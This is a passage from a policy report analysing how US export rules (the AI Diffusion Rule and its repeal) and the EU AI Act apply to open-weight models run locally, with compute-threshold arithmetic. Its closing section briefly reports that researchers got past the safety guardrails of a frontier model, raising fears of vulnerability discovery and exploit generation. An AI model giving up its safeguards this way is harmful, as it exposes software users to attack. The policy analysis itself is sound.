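# How the US AI Diffusion Rule and the EU AI Act treat open-weight models run locally

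## Open weights, local inference and the points where a law can apply

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model as files that anyone may download and run. The makers of the best-known chatbots instead keep these files on their own computers and sell access. Two laws set out to regulate advanced AI models according to how much computing was used to train them. The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation, in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026. The EU AI Act, a general law on AI products and the models inside them, has been in force since August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Both laws mainly target companies that build or supply models. How far either applies to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home or in an office depends on what that person does and who else is involved.

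### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A comparatively short program combines the weights with a user's text to produce the next token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, then repeats the step with that token added. Anyone with the weights and a suitable program can run the model, but the program cannot generate text without the weights.

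When a developer keeps the weights closed, every request passes through the developer's service. The company can log the request, refuse it, ban the customer or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights loses these controls over the published copy. Özcan and colleagues call such models "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because most developers withhold the training data and much of the code, so a recipient can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

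In training, a developer feeds trillions of tokens through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get outputs. It happens for every question, on whatever machine holds the weights. Inference is local when the user controls that machine and no hosting company is involved.

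### From the training cluster to a private machine

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went through every step of this path in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot made it by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. This stage involved one company and required many chips in a few places. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, describes existing compute rules as designed for this kind of long, expensive and geographically concentrated computation. A government with jurisdiction over the company can demand reports, require tests or forbid the work. A foreign government has fewer options, chiefly controlling the sale of chips.

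Moonshot announced the model on its Kimi site on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. For those two weeks, K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model, available only through Moonshot's products and paid interface. Moonshot then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

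A regulator can act more easily on the upload than on any later step, because the upload is public and has a date, a named publisher and a named host. In this case the publisher is in Beijing and the host is in New York, so a US authority can reach the host even though it cannot easily reach the publisher. An authority could forbid publication, attach conditions to it or order the host to take the files down. Where no law intervenes, the developer alone decides, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) objects strongly that no shared standard guides that decision. A takedown order stops further downloads from only one site, and there are others. Chinese platforms such as AtomGit have over 11 million registered users, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

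When a user downloads a model, the host can count the download, and a state could require the host to check identities or refuse certain countries. These controls work only while the host is the sole source, since anyone who has the files can copy them for someone else offline. The licence goes with the files, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that it binds anyone in practice. They cite the alleged Chinese military use of models from the US company Meta, despite an explicit prohibition in Meta's licence.

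The next step is compression, or quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT Home, 问舟 (2026) concluded that although anyone can download the model, almost nobody can run it on a consumer graphics card. The same compression reduces a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5, which fits on many gaming computers. Users can compress a model themselves or download a version that a volunteer or the developer has already compressed. An authority can see this step only if somebody uploads the result.

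Last, the user runs the model. For a model the size of K3.1 Pro, the "private machine" is a rack in a company's server room. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the equally large Kimi K3 on two servers with eight Nvidia data-centre chips each. Smaller models run on a desktop. Neither machine needs an outside connection once the files are on it.

Governments have fewer ways to control local inference than inference through a hosting firm, even when the weights are identical. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing inference, including token metering, account identification, rate limits and remote shut-off. Fifteen of them already have a technical basis in commercial use, but the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and the survey treats local deployment as a gap in coverage. The meters and switches run on a provider's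 servers, and local inference has no provider. A government can still influence only the hardware, and only at the point of sale.

### Why a training threshold does not register inference

Both laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The US rule drew its line at 10^26 operations, and the EU Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Researchers estimate training compute with a simple formula, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

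training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those used to process a given token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token; K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. For a simpler model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula, a little under the EU line.

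Inference is cheaper per token, because the program only runs the model forward and makes no adjustments to the weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the standard approximation:

inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. If it produced 30 tokens a second nonstop for a year (31.5 million seconds), it would perform about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. That is about 1/750,000 of 10^26 and 1/75,000 of 10^25.

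This rough figure leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows as a conversation gets longer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for this that rises in proportion to the length of the text. For a common 70-billion-parameter design (80 layers, each with 64 attention heads of 128 dimensions), a text of 100,000 tokens nearly triples the computation per token. Even if every token generated in the year required that much, 10^26 would still be about 260,000 times the year's total. Thirty tokens a second is also a high estimate for a home machine. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests in which a $4,000 computer ran a 27-billion-parameter model for one user at 19.8 tokens a second. A year at that speed comes to about 3.4 × 10^19 operations.

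The world's inference adds up to a large amount of computation, though any one private user's share is tiny. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* puts the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models, at roughly 2 × 10^12 tokens a day in late 2025. Assuming 100 billion active parameters, an overestimate for open models of the time, according to the paper, that makes 4 × 10^23 operations a day, or 10^26 in about eight months. Traffic has grown a great deal since then. Chinese models alone handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). On the same assumption, they would pass 10^26 operations in about a month. Some 750,000 of the imaginary home machines above would have to run for a year to reach the US figure.

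Ansari compared the EU presumption with a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory benchmarks, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. A training threshold classifies a model once, by how much computing was used to train it. Running a model above the threshold takes only the computing needed for inference, and the model's class stays the same however many copies exist. The classification also doesn't count capability gained by spending more computing on each answer, for instance by sampling many attempts and picking the best. Ansari suggests that a developer might use such methods to get from 10^24 training operations what would otherwise take 10^26. The figures are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that more computing at inference can make up for less in training.

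### What open models can do, and on what hardware

In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, though how many depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the open-weight model of that name 55 points on an index of ten evaluations. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Newer closed models followed in November. In the Agent Arena ranking, which draws on more than 17,500 real working sessions with K3.1 Pro, the model came first among open models but 13th overall, as 问舟 reported. Developers can tune a model towards well-known benchmarks, so the Agent Arena result is probably closer to what ordinary users would notice.

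In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag behind closed models since January at four months on its general capabilities index. For cyber capabilities, an October entry in its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model. For a regulator, the lag is roughly the time from when a company first offers a capability through its own service until that capability is available in files that nobody can withdraw.

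Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, publish most of the strongest open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year. People's Daily, also a state outlet, cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, which surely includes many automated and repeated downloads. Fewer American companies publish strong open models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, name Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, and rate Reflection's Beam 1.0 the strongest American model under a permissive licence.

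The hardware these models need separates them more sharply than their country of origin does. Memory is the main constraint, since the weights have to fit in it. *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) matches 8 gigabytes of graphics memory with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 24 gigabytes with 32 billion at 4 bits, and 48 gigabytes or more with 70 billion. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a new class of desktops and laptops with 128 gigabytes, built to run models locally. Brand and Lambert think a strong laptop of this kind can run Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super. Private users with such hardware are further behind the frontier than the headline lag suggests. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run models equal to the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the practical lag might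 be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

### Three meanings of "unregulated", and four questions

People often call local inference unregulated. The word can carry any of three claims:

- Nobody needs permission to obtain the weights. This concerns supply. The January 2025 US rule did require permission to export certain closed weights, under an entry numbered ECCN 4E091, and left published weights outside it.
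- No duty attaches to running the model. This concerns the user, and it can only mean duties specific to AI, such as keeping records or telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The law of fraud or of data protection applies at home as it does anywhere else.
- No authority can observe the running. This is a claim about fact, and it may hold whatever the statutes contain.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A state could forbid private possession of a model but have no way to detect violations. A hosting company's customer may have no AI-specific legal duties even though the company logs every request. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to establish another, yet people often switch between them when arguing about local models.

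Four questions help identify where a particular law or proposal applies. The first is whom it binds: the developer, the site that hosts the files, the seller of the hardware or the user. The second is what act triggers the duty. Exporting weights, publishing them and using them at work are different acts, often by different people, and a rule on one may not cover the others. The third is what threshold it sets and what that threshold counts. The EU's figure of 10^25, for example, counts the operations used to train a model, not how heavily anyone uses it. The fourth is what power remains after download. A fine may deter a publisher's next release, and a ban may keep law-abiding firms from using the last one, but neither stops the copies from running for anyone willing to ignore the law.

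## The January 2025 US rule on model weights

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, anyone who sent the weights of a very large unpublished model abroad needed a US government licence, and so did a foreign holder who passed them on. Publishing or running weights needed no licence. The official text is *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. It opens with a long preamble giving reasons, followed by the amendments that had legal force. Where the two conflict, as they do in places, the amendments take precedence.

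Most of the rule dealt with chips. The short part on model weights relied on definitions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Three kinds of act can require a licence under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines them:

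- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Copying weights to a server in Frankfurt counts as much as posting a hard drive there. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
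- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a Dutch firm sells its copy of some controlled file to another Dutch firm.

The definitions matter only for items "subject to the EAR". These include all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items. A person has no obligations under the EAR if neither their item nor their activity is subject to it.

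Some transfers of technology do not count as exports. A company may give technology to a US citizen inside the United States. It may also store unclassified technology abroad if it encrypts the files end to end to a federal standard and doesn't deliberately keep them in a country of concern, such as China. So a developer could have kept an encrypted backup of its weights in a foreign data centre without exporting them.

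### Which weights the rule controlled

The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the EAR's list of controlled items. This entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant any value learned during training, so the entry applied to the weights and not to the program that runs them.

BIS counted six operations per active parameter for each training token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would exceed the threshold after about 170 trillion tokens. The total included fine-tuning and other later training, but not data collection and curation.

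Another note covered synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Even a small model could therefore be controlled. An unpublished 8-billion-parameter model trained mostly on the unpublished outputs of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would have counted as above 2 × 10^26, though it would run on an ordinary gaming computer. The note was presumably meant to stop developers from passing a controlled model's abilities to a smaller model and exporting that instead.

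### The licence and the exception for allied firms

Exporting, reexporting or transferring a 4E091 file to or within any country required a licence. If the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside a short list of countries, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The preamble is inconsistent, applying that presumption to every application for weights on one page and a presumption of approval to listed destinations on the next. The amendments contain only the presumption of denial for companies headquartered outside the listed countries.

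Nine of the 19 names on the list were outside the EU: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were on it: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

Companies based in these places could receive controlled weights without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Eligibility depended on where the company had its headquarters, so a German company could have used the exception for a data centre in Warsaw, but a Polish company could not have used it for one in Berlin. No company could use it in China, Macau or another country of concern. Permanent employees of companies based in the listed places were also exempt from the deemed-export rule, so an American laboratory would not have needed a licence for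 each foreign engineer on its staff.

The exception set security conditions for the building that held the weights, including a federal standard for sensitive cloud systems, windowless server rooms, vetted staff, and either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and cap the rate at which data could leave through each interface. If the cap was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. For a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro (5.6 terabytes), the six-month threshold is roughly 355 kilobytes a second.

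### Weights produced abroad

Through what the regulations call a foreign direct product rule, BIS also extended its jurisdiction to weights above the threshold that were produced outside the United States, even if no American was involved. The weights were covered if the developer had produced them on chips or servers that were subject to the EAR and on its list of advanced computing items. Most hardware capable of training so large a model met these conditions, since BIS had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

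A note to the provision covered foreign-produced weights even after fine-tuning, quantization or other modification. A controlled model therefore remained controlled if someone compressed it to a quarter of its size or finished its training on chips outside US jurisdiction.

Under the rule, a Beijing company that trained a private model above the line on such chips would have needed a US licence to send it to a customer in Brazil, though it is hard to see how BIS would have learned of the transfer. The provision had more practical effect on companies that depend on American suppliers or do business in the United States. BIS also warned cloud companies about customers based outside the listed countries who rent computers to train a model above the line. It regarded the risk of unlicensed export in such cases as substantial, and told the cloud company to ask about the customer's plans and either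 apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

### Published weights

None of this applied to published weights. A note to the 4E091 entry excluded them, using the EAR's existing definition of "published". According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The listed ways of making it available include posting it on a public website, open subscriptions, public libraries and unlimited distribution at a conference.

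The principle is much older than the AI rule. A question-and-answer section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers a company that sells specialist software and databases by mail order. It needs no licence to sell to foreign customers if its price does not exceed the cost of production and distribution. Even if the price is higher, the regulations do not cover technology and source code held in a library open to the public.

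Under the definition, whether weights are published depends on whether others may pass them on. A developer who gave weights to twenty universities under a confidentiality agreement would not have published them. A developer who lets anyone download weights but forbids certain uses, as Meta does with military use, probably has published them, because restricting use does not restrict dissemination. A licence that allowed downloads but banned redistribution would be a harder case. Stolen weights that a thief put online would also be harder to classify, because the definition does not depend on who made them available.

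The eCFR lists two kinds of published material that remain subject to the EAR. One is encryption software, unless it meets extra conditions. The other is files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm. Even making controlled encryption software available online to people abroad can count as an export. BIS could have used these exceptions as a model for controlling published weights, but it chose to leave weights under the ordinary rule that published material is not subject to the EAR.

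The weights of a closed model remained under US jurisdiction through every later sale and shipment, at least in law. Once a developer published them, that jurisdiction ended for every copy, including those already abroad. Nothing in the definition suggests that a developer could restore it by deleting the original download page.

### The moving threshold

A second note to the entry raised the threshold as published models improved. According to the preamble, closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model would need no licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model when a better one was freely available.

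The amendments used a different test, and the difference can change the result. They compared operations, not power. BIS would take the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call that number N. A closed model trained with fewer than N operations was free. Combined with the fixed line, this gives:

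licence needed if the weights are unpublished and training operations ≥ the larger of 10^26 and N

N can differ from the number of operations that went into the published model. It is lower if the developer wasted computing and higher if the developer used secret techniques that saved computing.

The test could also have exempted stronger models while restricting weaker ones. A company with excellent private methods might have used fewer than N operations to train a closed model that beat every published one, and then exported it freely. A company that trained inefficiently might have needed a licence for a closed model weaker than one on a public website. BIS had already accepted training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, and the moving threshold had the same flaw.

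To give exporters some certainty, the note added that N should not fall as training methods improve, though it could rise as better models were published. An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance, or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had issued one. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a ruling. Hardly any company could have worked out N confidently by itself, because N depends on the choice of benchmarks and on an estimate of a training run that nobody has carried out.

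### Fine-tuned open models

Many users of open weights train them further on their own data and keep the result private. That result is not published, so without a special provision a fine-tune of a public model above 10^26 could have fallen under the control. BIS therefore excluded models derived from published weights, up to a limit on the additional training:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of N

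The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the binding note gives 2.5 × 10^25. The percentage replaces the fixed figure once N exceeds 10^26.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, an allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cover about 60 trillion tokens of extra training, four times the 15 trillion in the earlier example of training such a model from scratch. No hobbyist and very few companies would come near that limit. Exceeding the allowance did not by itself make a model controlled, because the total operations still had to reach both 10^26 and N.

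### BIS's reasons, and its view of open models

The national security case rested on what hostile users might do with a leading model on their own machines. BIS cited US intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers build safeguards into the services they offer, but someone who holds the weights can more easily remove those safeguards. One leak could be permanent, since ordinary computers can copy the files and send them anywhere. BIS therefore wanted to examine individual recipients of weights and not just restrict a few countries.

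BIS thought weights were a good thing to control because a rival needs them and cannot easily make its own. Model designs and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but producing comparable weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The rule's chip controls were meant to limit access to those chips.

The training-compute threshold of 10^26 was at the upper limit of existing models. Weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, and foreign suppliers had similar models, so BIS thought controlling them would be useless. It expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. It also wrote that it would consider better measures of capability than training compute as they became available.

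BIS based its treatment of open models partly on the state of the market. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had been trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had private techniques that got better performance from the same amount.

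BIS also weighed the benefits of publishing model weights. Publication lets small research groups study safety and work on defences against cyberattacks, and it lets governments and outside researchers examine a model's risks. Small companies can build products that need expertise the big developers lack, such as the translation applications BIS mentioned. Closed weights, by contrast, are available only to their developer, those who negotiate with it, and anyone who steals them. BIS concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

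BIS wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open-weight models, and that the government would keep watching for risks that might justify action. The exemption therefore reflected a judgement about the models of early 2025, though it relied on a legal principle unrelated to AI.

### Four files

The first example is a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a time when no published model has used nearly as much computation. Its weights are a 4E091 item. The American developer may move a copy to its own data centre in Singapore under the exception for allied firms, if the data centre meets the security conditions. It may send a copy to a French company on the same terms. A bank based in Warsaw needs a licence to have the model on its own servers, which BIS would presumptively refuse, but it can use the model over the internet without one.

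If the developer posts the same file on a public website, it becomes published technology and is no longer subject to the EAR. The developer needs no licence to upload it. The Warsaw bank or a military laboratory in a country of concern can then download the file, and the EAR does not stop them from copying it to anyone else. Sanctions and other laws may still apply to the people involved.

Suppose a competitor holds a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and another developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26. Whether the closed model remains controlled depends on how many operations it would take to match the published model using the best published methods. If it would take about 2 × 10^26, the closed model is no longer controlled. If it would take only 1.2 × 10^26, that figure becomes the threshold and the closed model stays controlled. If the publisher relied on secret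 techniques and everyone else would need 3 × 10^26, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, which also releases closed models well above the published model's own total. The competitor would need guidance or a ruling from BIS to be sure.

Finally, a company downloads the public 2 × 10^26 model, trains it on confidential records and keeps the new weights private. If N is 2 × 10^26, the allowance for additional training is a quarter of N, or 5 × 10^25 operations. Below that, the company may send its version anywhere without a licence under this entry. If it uses 6 × 10^25, the exclusion for derived models no longer applies and the total of 2.6 × 10^26 exceeds N, so its version is controlled even though the original model is public.

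The rule does not make clear how companies that fine-tune on text from a closed model should count their training operations. Its note on synthetic data might require them to include the closed model's own training operations in the additional training, which could use up the whole allowance at once.

### Why running a model is not an export

In all four cases, the legal question was about moving a file. Running a model does not move its weights. A user in Ohio who runs a downloaded model at home sends nothing abroad and gives nothing to a foreign person, so there is no export under the EAR. The same would be true of a closed model above the threshold, although obtaining it might have been illegal.

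BIS had reached the same conclusion about rented computers long before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that supplying computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the supplier ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the supplier also sends the user controlled software, only that transfer is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this to software that foreign customers use on an American server to process their data, without downloading the software. BIS noted that technology might be exported in the process, but the software is not. A hosted language model fits this description well, because users send prompts and receive text while the weights stay on the server.

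BIS kept this position in the AI Diffusion Rule. It stated in the preamble that it was imposing no new restrictions on internet access to even the most advanced models. It repeated the point in guidelines for "validated end users", data-centre operators that it would approve in advance to receive large numbers of chips. Without authorisation, these operators could not train a model above the threshold outside the listed countries or for customers based outside them. Offering access to models over the internet, or renting out computers for inference, was "not prohibited", and would become prohibited only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing at home.

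The last sentence of the guidelines provided that nothing in them would "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An approved operator could therefore publish weights from its data centre despite the strict rules on storing and transferring them. The word "intentional" presumably excluded leaks from this exemption.

Export law does affect how models are used in two ways. First, an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so a foreign company that had received closed weights for one purpose might have needed a new licence to use them for another. This requirement applied only to controlled weights, and only to the change of use, not to each run. Second, US persons need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security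 explained in 2009. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so. The restriction covers services even when the items involved are outside the EAR, so an American who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme to use a published model could break it. The offence would be providing the help, whether or not it involved a model.

### Two objections

BIS invited comments on the rule until 15 May 2025, the same day companies were due to start complying. Companies never had to comply, but critics on opposite sides objected to the rule's design, and their arguments apply to any similar control.

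One complaint is that the exemption for published weights defeated the rule's purpose. A developer needed a licence to give a model to a single hospital in Warsaw, but could release it to the whole world, including hostile governments, without one. If the danger comes from people running a powerful model without supervision, publication is the greater risk, and the rule allowed it. The moving threshold made this worse, because one company could end the control on its competitors' closed models by publishing its own.

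BIS answered that the owners of the best models did not want to publish them. They guarded their weights as valuable property, and the public models were weaker. The control targeted theft and diversion of the newest models, and was meant to give developers and governments time to study each generation before it spread. Requiring a US licence to publish weights would also have raised constitutional questions and done little to restrain publishers in China.

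The answer holds only while open models stay well behind closed ones. Epoch AI measured a gap of about four months in 2026. At that gap, the rule would have protected a given level of capability for only a few months. That delay still has some value when defenders need time to prepare for a cyberattack tool, but it is much less protection than one would expect from the preamble's references to permanent access by terrorists.

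The opposite complaint is that any licence requirement for weights burdens developers for little gain. BIS acknowledged that American companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Under the rule, they would have had to count training operations, trace synthetic data, check where each recipient's parent company was based and bring foreign data centres up to the security standard. The fixed threshold would also have covered more models over time, since BIS expected leading developers to keep scaling up training several-fold each year.

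In BIS's defence, the control was narrow. It covered only unpublished frontier models, did not restrict access over the internet, and let American companies use their own secure buildings abroad without a licence. BIS expected the whole rule, including the chip controls, to add about 800 submissions, and estimated that the standard application form would take 29.6 minutes to complete. Those figures cover paperwork but not the cost of a compliant data centre, so they do little to address the complaint. The moving threshold offered more relief, but its timing depended on when someone published the next strong open model.

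The rule would have burdened customers more than developers. A bank in Warsaw or Mumbai that wanted to run a leading American model on its own servers, perhaps to keep client data in-house, could not realistically have obtained a closed model above the threshold. It could have used that model through a hosted service or downloaded a published one. For companies outside the 19 listed places, published weights would have been almost the only lawful way to run a near-frontier model locally, and Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest published models.

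## What US export controls have reached since May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In that time, Commerce restricted two closed American models by private letter, lifted the restriction 18 days later, and issued a new control on foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. These measures bind developers, chip sellers and data-centre operators. They impose no duty on a person who runs downloaded weights at home, although the newest measure can make the hardware harder to buy in some countries.

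### How the Diffusion Rule ended

In its May 2025 press release, Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told enforcement staff not to apply them. Commerce wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The PDF was accurate, because a US agency has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. Commerce later confirmed this to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Until Commerce issued that regulation, the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, including ECCN 4E091, its entry for advanced closed weights.

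A developer who sent covered weights abroad without a licence in the autumn of 2025, for example, was therefore breaking a regulation that nobody enforced. Pillsbury (2026), a US law firm, advised exporters of such weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could in principle have pursued the shipment. The press release would have given the developer a good defence, but it did not remove the licence requirement.

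Not enforcing the Diffusion Rule changed less for chips than the announcement suggested, because older rules already required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, BIS confirmed that this requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Model weights, by contrast, had no entry in the older rules.

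Commerce had promised a simpler replacement. On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations listed a Commerce rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review, and on 13 March Commerce withdrew it. Freifeld of Reuters described a draft in which foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, while companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their own governments. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. A US official told Reuters that the document "was always a draft", while a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

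The terms reporters described all concern chips, and it is unclear what the draft would have done about weights. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes the government's regulatory agenda, which mentioned only rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove it. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or the GAO.

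The GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935. It found that the rescission planned in the press release was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The instruction not to enforce the rule, however, was final. Since it applied to every company the rule covered and governed their future conduct, the GAO held that the instruction was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

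Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement. The GAO had accepted similar arguments before. When the Education Department suspended penalties for missed student-loan payments for twelve months, the GAO found that the department did not have to submit the policy, because borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued. In the GAO's view, Commerce had gone further by acting as though the licence requirement no longer existed. The GAO also cited Commerce's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

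The decision established that 4E091 was still law, though most people had stopped thinking about it a year earlier, but it changed little in practice. Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would. Even if BIS had submitted it, a resolution of disapproval would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the president's own administration had made the policy.

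### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS planned to repeal the rule formally by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It repealed the rule on 19 November through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a regulation mainly about chips in foreign data centres. The regulation took effect on publication, with public comments to follow.

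It deleted 4E091 and several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two surviving parts of the Diffusion Rule, both concerning hardware. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a licence exception for certain transfers connected with making chips. The other is the worldwide scope of the provision that gives the United States jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips produced with US technology. The parallel provision for weights trained abroad depended on 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

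Closed American weights presumably remain subject to the EAR, like other US-origin items. Without their own entry, they would fall into the regulations' catch-all class, where exports need a licence mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and weapons-related uses. The bank in Warsaw that needed a licence under the Diffusion Rule would now need only the developer's agreement. The repeal changed nothing for published weights, because the entry had never covered them.

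### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A month after the GAO confirmed that 4E091 was still in force, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without using it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails added for public use.

Within days of Fable's release, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the fear that users could then find unknown software vulnerabilities and generate working code to exploit them. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and to reviewers at the National Security Agency.

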